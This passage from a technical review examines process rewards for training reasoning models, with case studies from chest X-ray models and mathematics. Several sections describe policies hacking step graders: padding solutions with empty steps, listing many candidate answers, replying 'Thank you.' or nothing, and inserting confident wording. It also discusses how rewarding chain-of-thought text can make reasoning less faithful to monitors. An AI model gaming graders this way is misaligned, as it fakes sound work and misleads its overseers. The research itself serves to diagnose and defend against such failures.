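| No pneumothorax (air around the lung) | not mentioned | correct |
| Small nodule in the right lung | not mentioned | wrong |

The reward is 2/4, or 0.5. If the nodule is real and the radiologist overlooked it, training discourages the policy from reporting it. If the radiologist overlooked a pneumothorax, the policy is rewarded for saying there is none. The policy can also raise its score to 6/8, or 0.75, by listing four more normal findings, even if they are irrelevant to the question. Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings from their metric partly to prevent this inflation.

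Unlike CX-Mind, ChestX-Reasoner gives the factuality reward even when the answer is wrong. It adds up three rewards, for factuality, format and the answer, each worth up to 1 point. On a multiple-choice question with correct formatting, a wrong answer with fully supported findings earns 2 points, the same as a right answer with no supported findings. On open questions, the answer reward is a similarity score from *RaTEScore* (2024), which compares medical terms and allows for synonyms. The score's rank correlation with the six radiologists' error counts in ReXVal was 0.527.

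Adding the factuality reward raised the model's average reasoning score from 0.512 to 0.525. The score is the mean of factuality, completeness (the share of the reference findings that the model covers) and effectiveness (the share of the model's findings that appear in the reference reasoning). The gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, because a rise of 0.04 in factuality alone would account for all of it.

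The finished model's factuality averaged 0.70 across five tasks, while its completeness averaged 0.35. The reward does not directly correct this imbalance, since a policy that mentions just one well-supported finding receives the maximum factuality score.

Fan and colleagues had radiologists check the reference reasoning for the test questions against the image and the original report. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average ratings were 7.83 for factuality, 7.25 for validity and 7.97 for completeness. The researchers removed any chain that scored below 5 on any of the three. These ratings are good, but they cover only about a thousand test examples. For the 59,000 training examples, the main safeguard was an automatic filter that required every finding to pass the factuality check. Before filtering, the chains' average factuality was 0.82, so on average nearly a fifth of a chain's findings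 lacked support in the report that GPT-4o had drawn on.

### What the references leave out

Radiology reports omit some findings. Baharoon and colleagues note that radiologists differ in whether they mention harmless changes such as a worn spine in an older patient. Li and colleagues' work on a test set from a Shanghai hospital gives a rough idea of how often reports fall short as references. They started with 8,059 good-quality images whose reports described one of the target conditions, then discarded 4,028, about half, because the reports were too brief or the labels didn't match. The paper doesn't give separate counts for the two reasons.

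A reference also records only one answer, even where several may be acceptable. In an example from ChestX-Reasoner's training data, the question is which finding is in the X-ray, and the options include lung opacity (any abnormally white area), support devices and atelectasis. The reference reasoning includes a mild opacity, monitoring leads and atelectasis, but the reference answer is atelectasis alone. A model that chose lung opacity would get no answer reward, even though the reference reasoning describes an opacity.

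Writing style also affects how well metrics agree with experts. *ReXamine-Global* (2024) compared metrics with expert scores at hospitals in six countries. For BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs, the correlation was −0.48 at the Australian hospital and −0.20 at the Saudi one. When the researchers rewrote the reference reports in a standard style, the correlation weakened to −0.10 at the Australian hospital and stayed the same at the Saudi one. The rewriting was meant to preserve the medical content, so much of the agreement at the Australian hospital seems to have depended on how its radiologists wrote.

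Experts also disagree with each other. The closest measurement for individual reasoning steps comes from physicians reading text cases, not radiologists reading images. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians independently marked the errors in 1,000 chains of medical reasoning and agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Language models had inserted the errors, so they were probably easier to agree on than natural mistakes.

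Even this level of disagreement matters when a reward requires every step to match. If two physicians agree on each step 84.7% of the time, and the steps are independent, they agree on all of five steps only 44% of the time. One physician would therefore usually miss an all-or-none bonus based on the other's answers.

Zheng and colleagues mostly dealt with disputed labels by removing them. They accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and discarded 1,600 of 14,982 candidate questions whose corrections failed this vote. This makes the labels more consistent, but removes cases where a physician knew something the models didn't.

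Some references are wrong. In one of ChestX-Reasoner's published examples, the question is which set of findings an X-ray shows. The reference reasoning rules out an enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs), an enlarged heart, lung opacity and oedema, and confirms only a catheter, but then concludes with the option listing all five. Either the recorded answer or the reasoning is wrong on four points, and a policy rewarded for matching both gets contradictory training signals. The automatic filter can't catch this because it compares the findings with the report, not the answer.

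Finally, reference annotations lose the radiologist's uncertainty. Another reference chain describes opacities "possibly linked to past pneumonia" and then gives pneumonia as a definite finding. CX-Mind's format also forces a definite answer, since each disease on the list must be either confirmed or ruled out. A policy that hedges where the radiologist hedged earns no extra reward and may score lower than one that states the diagnosis outright. Overlap measures don't help either. BLEU and ROUGE-L failed all three cases that Baharoon and colleagues designed to test diagnostic precision, where a report might claim too much or too little from the image.

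### Clinicians' ratings of CX-Mind

Li and colleagues asked internists and surgeons from several medical centres to rate CX-Mind and three other models on 390 chest X-rays, 30 for each of 13 conditions. That gave 1,560 responses to rate. The clinicians scored each one from 1 to 5 on five scales:

- clinical relevance
- logical coherence
- support from evidence
- coverage of alternative diagnoses
- clarity of explanation

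CX-Mind had the highest average on all five. ChestX-Reasoner averaged around 3.5, and the other two models scored lower.

The study shows that clinicians liked CX-Mind's explanations, which matters for a tool they are meant to use, but it is much weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound. The raters saw the reference answer next to each response, so they could mark down a model for disagreeing with the record without forming an independent view of the image. They also weren't radiologists, whose judgement the references are supposed to represent.

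The researchers hid the models' names, but CX-Mind's alternation between thinking and answers is easy to recognise. It also lists and rules out alternative diagnoses by design, which gives it an advantage on the fourth scale. The set contained no healthy patients, so the ratings don't show how often each model would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. About 10% of the cases appeared twice to test each rater's consistency, but this doesn't measure agreement between raters.

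None of the four models was a version of CX-Mind trained without process rewards, so CX-Mind's higher ratings could come from its other training data, its output format or its worked examples. A better study would have radiologists read the images first, without any reference answer, and then rate versions of the same model trained with and without process rewards.

### Checking steps against guidelines

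General medical knowledge can be used instead of a patient's report. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the reasoning steps in answers to medical exam questions. For each question, software retrieved relevant passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references, and Gemini used those passages and the correct answer to judge each step. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on the labels, which cost about $20 to produce.

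In one example, a model wrote that a blockage in a fetus's urinary tract can cause too much amniotic fluid, but a retrieved passage states that it causes too little. PRMs trained on sampled continuations gave the false step a fairly high score, while Med-PRM, which also takes the retrieved passages as input, gave it a low one.

To test the labels, two medical students and a physician judged 180 steps from six questions. The table shows how well the labels correlate with their judgements. The methods in the two lower rows use sampled continuations, as Math-Shepherd does.

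| Source of step labels | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with retrieved passages | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Continuations, share that succeed | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Continuations, any success counts | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The advantage on harder questions is large, but six questions are a very small sample. The labels still depend on the recorded answer, because Gemini was told to score an explanation 0 if it didn't match that answer. If the recorded answer is wrong, correct steps that lead to a different answer can be labelled as errors.

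The trained PRM did poorly in Zheng and colleagues' later test. It caught 83.8% of the erroneous steps, but its overall score of 56.1% implies that it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, a grader like that would mostly discourage sound reasoning. GPT-5.4, with no special training for the task, scored 75.4%, and a PRM of the same size as Med-PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on their own data scored 86.6%. A grader that goes through the steps one by one has trouble noticing a missing step. Even Zheng and colleagues' PRM found only 53.4% of the errors in which a necessary step was missing and 68.8% of those in which a safety check was missing.

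Yun and colleagues used their PRM to choose between finished answers and to select examples for further training, but not for reinforcement learning. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a medical PRM when updating a policy, on questions whose answers are unavailable during training. The PRM's mistakes matter more there because they can't be corrected against a recorded answer.

For X-rays, guidelines can support the step from a finding to a diagnosis, but not the finding itself. A textbook can confirm that blunted costophrenic angles suggest an effusion, but checking whether a patient's angles are blunted requires the image. The rule-based checks that Pronesti and colleagues applied to medical trials have the same limit. CX-Mind's references are weakest where GPT-4o invented arguments for ruling out diseases. A guideline check could replace those arguments, but checking the findings would still require a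 radiologist or a reliable record.

### Rubrics, more references and clinicians' time

Baharoon and colleagues' metric shows what experts can add by writing down how much each kind of mistake matters. They developed its guidelines with cardiothoracic radiologists. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, a finding that affects treatment but isn't urgent 0.5, a minor one 0.25 and an expected or harmless one 0. The weight depends on the patient, so calcium in the aorta counts for nothing at 75 but may count for 0.5 at 25. As long as the result isn't negative, the score is

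$$S = \frac{C - E}{W}$$

where W is the total weight of the abnormal findings in the reference report, C is the credit for those the model also reports, and E is the weight of any it invents. If the reference lists a life-threatening pneumothorax and a moderate effusion, W is 1.5. A model that reports only the pneumothorax scores 0.67, and one that reports only the effusion scores 0.33. If it reports both but puts the pneumothorax in the wrong lung, the credit for that finding falls from 1 to 0.67 and the score is 0.78.

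Weighting mistakes this way brought the metric closer to radiologists' judgements. The weighted error count had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the number of significant errors in ReXVal, clearly higher than ROUGE-L's. The metric also passed all 30 difficult cases, though this is less impressive because the same researchers designed both the metric and the cases.

As a process reward, such a rubric would reward a policy less for a remark about the spine than for finding a collapsed lung. But Baharoon and colleagues built it to evaluate finished reports and didn't train a policy with it. It still relies on a single reference report, so a real abnormality that the radiologist left out counts as made up.

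Reports from several radiologists would help with that. If a radiologist mentions a certain minor finding 60% of the time, one report omits it 40% of the time, but three independent reports all omit it only 6% of the time. The designer could accept any finding that appears in at least one report, but this would also accept more false findings. If each radiologist wrongly reports a given abnormality 5% of the time, at least one of three will do so 14% of the time. Requiring at least two of the three to agree brings this below 1%, but then the minor finding is missed 35% of the time. A reward could use both rules, giving full credit for findings that most radiologists report and no penalty for findings that only one reports. Neither CX-Mind nor ChestX-Reasoner uses more than one report per examination, probably because hospitals rarely produce more than one.

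Li and colleagues suggest human feedback during training as future work. Rating every attempt would be infeasible, because CX-Mind samples ten attempts at each of the 64 questions in a batch, and at one minute per attempt a clinician would need almost 11 hours to rate them. Clinicians could instead rate a small sample to check whether the automatic reward still matches their ratings as the policy changes.

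Clinicians could also correct the labels before training starts. Zheng and colleagues trained PRMs on their data with and without physicians' review. Review raised the share of erroneous steps the PRM detected from 70.1% to 76.7% and lowered the share of error-free chains with a false alarm from 5.6% to 2.1%. Keeping reviewed examples with missing safety checks in the training data, rather than removing them, raised detection of that kind of error by 20 points, but it also raised false alarms on error-free chains by 1.6 points. If clinicians have time for only a few corrections, missing steps look like a good place to start, since ChestX-Reasoner's factuality reward can't detect them.

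## How models exploit step rewards, and what this means for reading their reasoning

A PRM that ranks fixed solutions well can still fail once a policy trains against it. The PRM in *Stop Summation* averaged an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the previous best of 56.5. Using it to choose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem gave a correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer. But every run trained only on this PRM's scores ended in reward hacking.

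A model can learn to exploit even a small blind spot in a process reward model (PRM). Suppose one attempt in a thousand uses a trick that earns a perfect score for a wrong solution. If the PRM only picks the best of eight solutions from a fixed model, the trick turns up in fewer than 1% of sets and does little harm. In training, each use of the trick gets a high advantage, which makes the next use more likely. If each update multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.5, it will appear in about half of all attempts after 17 updates.

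### Listing candidates and padding solutions

Policies can exploit both trained graders and simple rules. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* at first used a rule that accepted an intermediate answer if its text contained the recorded answer anywhere. Models soon wrote long answers that listed many candidates, such as 41, 42 and 43 when the right value was 42. If ten values are equally likely, listing all ten instead of guessing one raises the chance of a match from 10% to 100%.

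The researchers switched to exact matching, which gives such a list no reward. But it also rejects a correct answer with extra words, such as "Tanzania, in East Africa".

A common way to exploit a PRM is to pad a solution with extra steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics, giving it 5 points for a right answer plus the PRM's score for every step. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 without containing any mathematics. It then added many more steps, some with only a single word or symbol. Three of these scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but every positive score raised the total, and the whole attempt scored 146 points.

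Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r_k and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A good step then earns nothing and a poor one costs something. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. For an attempt with K steps,

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

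Adding these up cancels everything except the first step's score. Suppose a correct four-step solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the policy inserts ten trivial steps, each scoring 0.95, before the last one. The table compares the step reward for the whole attempt under several rules, with η = 0.85.

| Rule | Four steps | With ten trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.55 | 13.05 |
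| Sum, minus 0.1 per step | 3.15 | 11.65 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Clip | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A fixed penalty per step doesn't help here because each trivial step adds much more reward than the penalty subtracts. Averaging still rewards padding if the added steps score above the average. Gao and colleagues found similar weaknesses in both rules when they tested them on artificially repetitive solutions. Clip and Delta remove the gain from padding in this example. Under Clip, a useless step that scores 0.2 would lower the total reward by 0.65.

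Delta leaves a smaller incentive to write bland steps. For any step before the last, the rewards from that step onward add up to its own score, so the step still gets credit for looking good. If the final answer is right either way, a bland step that scores 0.95 gets more credit than a difficult one that scores 0.6. The policy can no longer build up credit by writing many bland steps, but it may still prefer them to difficult ones.

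The next table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and raw step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Right answers and normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
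| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Normalising the scores, as Shao and colleagues did, only delayed the damage. Clip and Delta prevented it, but even the two combined beat rewarding only correct final answers by less than a point.

### Planning without solving, and empty replies

*Stop Summation* describes three kinds of reward hacking. In one, the policy learned to plan without calculating when the reward was the sum of the step scores. The other two can occur even when the lowest step score determines the reward.

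In one case, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step because the baseline subtracted the group's average score once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two attempts each have a total score of 0.6. An attempt with two steps ends up with 0.4, while one with ten steps ends up with −0.4. The researchers fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens instead of steps and dividing by the maximum response length, so that splitting a solution into more steps no longer lowers its score.

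In the other case, the policy replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether a harmless opening is the entire reply. Using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole reply doesn't help, because a reply with one harmless line has no bad step to lower it.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw much the same failure with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, without checking its answers. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

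A PRM from another family, Skywork, led to elaborate but wrong solutions instead. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model scored 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

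The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it is hardly evidence of better mathematics when accuracy is this low. The experiment is also close to a worst case, because the problems were far too hard for the model. In *Stop Summation*, where the problems were easier, training on step scores alone raised accuracy considerably before hacking began.

Answer checks don't rule out a collapse either. In another run from *Stop Summation*, the policy trained on step scores at double weight, with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Up to step 360, its long and repetitive responses were all wrong. At step 361, a few such responses reached the right answer and earned the full outcome reward. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed.

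The researchers then tried treating highly repetitive correct answers as wrong. This made little difference, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

### Testing a PRM before training

Tiwari and colleagues tried two tests that take little compute to predict these failures, but neither predicted what happened in training. A test that worked would let developers reject a weak PRM before training a model with it.

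In the first, they edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rewording lowered the average score by only 0.01 for the Qwen PRM and 0.02 for a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, so both seemed insensitive to style. But when a policy had trained against the smaller Skywork PRM, rewording removed 43% of the gain, presumably because the policy had found stylistic habits that are rare in ordinary solutions. The edits did reveal a weakness in the Skywork PRM's judgment of logic, since inserting a false assumption lowered its average score by only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen PRM.

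The second test was a search for strings of tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on problems that the search hadn't used. The same search failed against the Qwen PRM, whose score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But the policy exploited this same PRM within 100 updates. Unlike the search, the policy didn't have to keep the flawed solution in its output.

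*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions by making changes that should not affect correctness: adding redundant steps, reordering independent steps, or inserting words such as "clearly". The table shows how often each change raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

| PRM | Redundant steps | Reordering | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
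| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

RLHFlow looks the most robust, but its scores correlated with correctness at only 0.10 to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose. The analysis in *EST-PRM* assumes that a solution's score is the average of its step scores. If the score were instead the lowest step score, redundant steps could raise it only by changing how the PRM judged the original steps, so the 47.6% probably overstates the risk for methods like the one in *Stop Summation*.

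Confident wording has a smaller effect, but it matters for anyone who reads the reasoning, because a policy trained against such a PRM could learn to write "clearly" before steps it has no good grounds for.

### What the defences stop

Adding outcome rewards helps if the step rewards can't outgrow them. In *Stop Summation*, checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable when the reward was the lowest step score, but it didn't prevent the early collapse when the reward was the sum of the step scores. Gao and colleagues checked the answer to every question, but the 5 points for a right answer were small compared with a padded total of 146.

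Retraining the PRM on final-answer checks throughout training, as PRIME does, should lower the score of a trick that leads to wrong answers. But each round of retraining could raise the score of a trick that appears mostly in right answers, such as needless repetition. Preventing this would require examples that label the trick itself as bad. *Stop Summation* recommends that future PRMs judge such patterns as well as correctness.

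Combining several judges may help, because PRMs have different weaknesses. Shihab and colleagues tried to detect altered solutions by taking the lower of two scores, one from Math-Shepherd and one from a general language model acting as a critic. This method had an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting scores for length caught redundant steps but not reordering. Flagging unusual scores caught almost nothing, because the altered solutions scored within the normal range.

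Limits on length can backfire. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes several such limits, including a step-level penalty based on a trained estimate of the PRM's bias. In *ExpRL* (2026), the process rewards relied on headings that Qwen3-4B-Instruct normally writes between steps. After training with process rewards and a length limit, many responses had one heading or none, possibly as a side effect of the limit, which left few marked steps for a step-level reward to score.

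A run without the length limit kept its headings, but it also used a different version of the model, so the limit may not be the only cause. A designer who limits length should still track the number of steps, and could mark step boundaries in a way the policy doesn't control.

An answer gate would block greetings, empty replies and endless planning, because none reaches a right answer, but it does not block exploits that accompany one. Both solutions in the padding example pass the gate, and if they are the only two in a group, summing their step scores gives the padded one an advantage of +1 and the concise one −1. Solutions that list candidates or use confident wording can also pass, as could the repetitive right answers that preceded the collapse at step 365.

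The gate therefore needs a limit on what a right attempt can earn from its steps, which the interleaved-reasoning scheme has and CX-Mind lacks.

### Rewarding good reasoning and monitoring it

People concerned with AI safety have long had a reason to favour process rewards. Lightman and colleagues argued that an outcome reward can reinforce a bad way of reaching a good result, while a step reward directly encourages reasoning that people endorse and can follow. Uesato and colleagues also considered a system's incentive to tamper with whatever measures the outcome, which is weaker when people judge each step.

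The research organisation Ought argued more broadly in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for building AI systems from steps that people understand and can check, instead of optimising the whole system for its results. This approach matters most where results arrive too late to learn from, as with long-term policy advice, or where a system could score well on the chosen measures without producing good results.

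These arguments depend on the judge being able to tell sound reasoning from text that resembles it. A careful person or a strict program often can, but the PRMs described above gave high scores to empty headings, greetings and a promise to solve the problem step by step. A high score from one of them is therefore a poor substitute for human endorsement.

Developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch cheating or other misbehaviour. The main argument against rewarding this reasoning is that doing so can make it a less reliable sign of what drives the model, because the model can learn to write what the grader favours without changing how it reaches its decisions.

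How far the two arguments conflict depends on what the reward measures and how much the model needs the text. On a long calculation, a model may need to write correct intermediate results to reach the answer, so a reward for those results also improves the calculation. Checking algebra also gives the model little reason to hide anything. The danger is greater when the reward favours reasoning that sounds careful or well-intentioned, since a model can produce such text regardless of what it does next.

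Some laboratories have tried to avoid basing rewards on reasoning text. In 2025, OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on it, and its own policy is to avoid grading it during reinforcement learning. Under such a policy, a developer can still reward tool calls, intermediate answers and the solution shown to the user, but not the private reasoning that a monitor reads.

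Following the policy has proved difficult. In 2026, the safety organisation Redwood Research described several lapses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). It reported that the reward function had access to about 8% of the reasoning during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The problem also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

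Redwood Research warned that developers might now overlook ways these models game their training, or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models that learn from this reasoning could inherit the problem. Redwood also noted that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning, so protecting it hadn't been a top priority. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report returned to the subject, which thezvi (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

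OpenAI also graded reasoning by accident. It investigated the affected models and concluded that the training was unlikely to have made their reasoning much harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer broadly agreed, judging that the evidence removed 80% of the added concern about deploying those models. That figure is one expert's judgement, but it suggests that limited accidental grading need not ruin a model's reasoning as evidence. This may not apply to process rewards on the thinking, which grade it deliberately and often throughout training.

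The two interleaved schemes differ in whether they score the thinking. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* treats thinking as private and answers as public, and it scores only the answers. Training still changes the thinking, because the update also reinforces the thinking tokens in a successful attempt.

One result is that the thinking can be poor, as in the self-contradictory Knights and Knaves solution. A reader can at least see from the contradiction that something went wrong. Rewarding plausible thinking might have removed the contradiction from the text without improving the logic.

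CX-Mind also rewards the thinking according to how closely its wording matches the reference. Li and colleagues chose fixed rules because trained reward models are prone to hacking, but the lists of candidate answers show that a loose rule can be hacked too. For open questions, GPT-4o was instructed to use phrases such as "I observe" in the reference text, so the policy can earn reward for writing these phrases whether or not it detected the finding in the image.

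This may make the explanations more familiar and easier for clinicians to follow, but it also makes them weaker evidence of what the model detected. A clinician who wants to know whether CX-Mind used a finding would learn more from editing the part of the X-ray that shows it and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

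## How much process rewards add to training on outcomes alone

DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model without process rewards, although Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, had found a small benefit from them a year earlier. Results in later studies range from no benefit to gains of more than twenty points.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

The DeepSeek team tried PRMs early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them, for reasons recorded in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop. In general reasoning, fine-grained steps are hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), retraining takes substantial computing and complicates the rest of the training.

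These reasons come from an experienced team, but DeepSeek published no accuracy figures for a run with a PRM. The conditions also suited outcome rewards, because the model could already solve 15.6% of the competition problems in its main test before training. With a 15.6% chance of solving a question, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 93% of the time, so in few groups would every attempt fail and leave the model with nothing to learn from.

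DeepSeek did reward one property of the reasoning text, the share of words in the target language. It added this reward to stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning with DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model released in November 2025. A proof often has no final answer to check, so a second model reads the whole proof and grades it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a broadly sound one with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a seriously flawed one gets 0. To make the grader more reliable, DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the flaws the grader reports are real. The grade depends on the reasoning, but every token in a proof still shares one reward, so this is attempt-level credit. Other leading developers publish little about their rewards, so outsiders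 can't tell how widely they use step scores.

### A study in which no process reward worked

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model calculates the price of a dish from a chain of 5 to 14 equations hidden among irrelevant ones. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a long chain of if-then rules. About half the questions have no valid solution path, and the model should recognise this instead of inventing a conclusion.

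The researchers tried many process rewards, but none provided a useful training signal on either puzzle at any model size. They split the reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks or tags. They scored the steps using a language model as judge, a program that matched intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. They applied the step rewards to the thinking and the outcome reward to the answer, or mixed the two. They concluded that good step rewards were extremely hard to design and differed too much between algebra and logic to give a general method.

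This account is half a page in an appendix and gives no scores or settings, so it's hard to tell how well each design was tuned. The price puzzle was also an unusually bad starting point. After ordinary GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" to every question, which is right half the time. Before training, the largest model got 18.9% of the unanswerable questions right and 0.7% of the answerable ones. At those rates, five attempts would include at least one right answer about 65% of the time on an unanswerable question and 3% on an answerable one. Nearly every right answer that training could reinforce was therefore "Unknown".

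Step rewards would have had to overcome that pull, and they can reinforce only correct steps that the model writes. Two other remedies did work for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Adding a correct worked solution to every group raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%, and training first on small puzzles raised it to 97.1%. Both gave the model complete correct solutions to learn from, so the main obstacle was probably a shortage of such solutions.

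### How much outcomes reveal about steps

A theoretical result also counts against the need for step data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume that each step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these. A fixed policy has produced a set of attempts, and the learner sees only the totals. It fits a model of the step rewards so that they add up to the recorded totals, much as PRIME does with token rewards. They prove that the fitted model predicts the value of a policy π with an error of at most about

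$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, defined as the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the original policy did. If C is moderate, outcome data are almost as informative as step data, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

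Surprisingly, if the total rewards are accurate, the step rewards must be fairly accurate too, even though one step scored too high could offset another scored too low. This holds when many attempts reach the same state in different ways and continue from it in different ways. What happens next depends only on the state, so errors before it can't keep cancelling errors after it.

The argument fits language models badly because it relies on attempts sharing states. For example, a ten-step task might have two options per step, with the original policy picking the right one half the time and π always picking it. If the state records only the step number, π takes each right action twice as often, so C is 2. In a language model, the state is all the text so far, so π completes all ten steps correctly 1,024 times as often. C is then 1,024, and the guarantee requires about 500 times as many attempts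 as when C is 2. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is an action, their measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts.

Even with good coverage, the guarantee requires a thousand times as many attempts to keep the same error when attempts are ten times as long. This is an upper limit on the data needed, so it doesn't prove that step labels would save that much.

The theorem is also about what a learner could extract from a fixed set of attempts. GRPO collects new attempts during training and never fits step rewards, so it may fail to use some of the information in the outcomes. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision comes from limitations of the algorithms. A process reward could make up for those limitations, but so could a better way of using outcomes. The theorem also requires the step rewards to add up to the outcome, so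 it doesn't cover process rewards that penalise a right answer for bad reasoning.

A second theorem in the paper supports the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected result of any chosen policy (the prover) leads to the same best policy as the outcome reward. Rewarding the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy. The theorem doesn't address how quickly training reaches the best policy, so the choice of prover can still matter a great deal.

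### Small models and school arithmetic

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared process and outcome rewards by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, using five attempts per question and the same settings throughout. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

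| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Before training, answering directly | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| Half and half | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The ten-point lead of process-only training is too large to be explained by which 1,319 questions were in the test set. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because the paper gives only one figure per reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that conflicting signals caused the drop with 10% process reward, but it might be a chance difference between runs. The name "process only" is slightly misleading, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives the final answer, so the process reward normally covers the answer too.

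Contrary to the paper's abstract, the reasoning itself didn't clearly improve. On 45 questions examined in detail, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 56% before training. The process-only model's solutions also strayed furthest from the reference length. With the mixture of 90% process reward, 60% of solutions were well formed. Rewarding matching numbers evidently helped this small model calculate but didn't make its explanations coherent.

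*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that a small share of process reward helped. It used a reward gated by the final answer and varied the weight on matching a reference chain of reasoning. With outcome rewards alone, performance on abductive questions, which ask for the explanation of an observation, fell below its level before training. Giving 20% of the weight to the reasoning was enough to repair this. The gate may explain why a small share helped here but not in the arithmetic study, though the tasks also differ.

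### Asking one question per step

Process rewards add the most for agents that take many actions before they learn whether they have succeeded. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two such tasks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, with up to 50 actions per attempt. In WebShop, the agent has up to 15 actions to find and buy a product that matches an instruction. In the first round of training, the model failed all eight attempts in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop.

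Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each action, it gives the probability p that the action made progress. The software turns this into a credit and adds it to the ordinary advantage:

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

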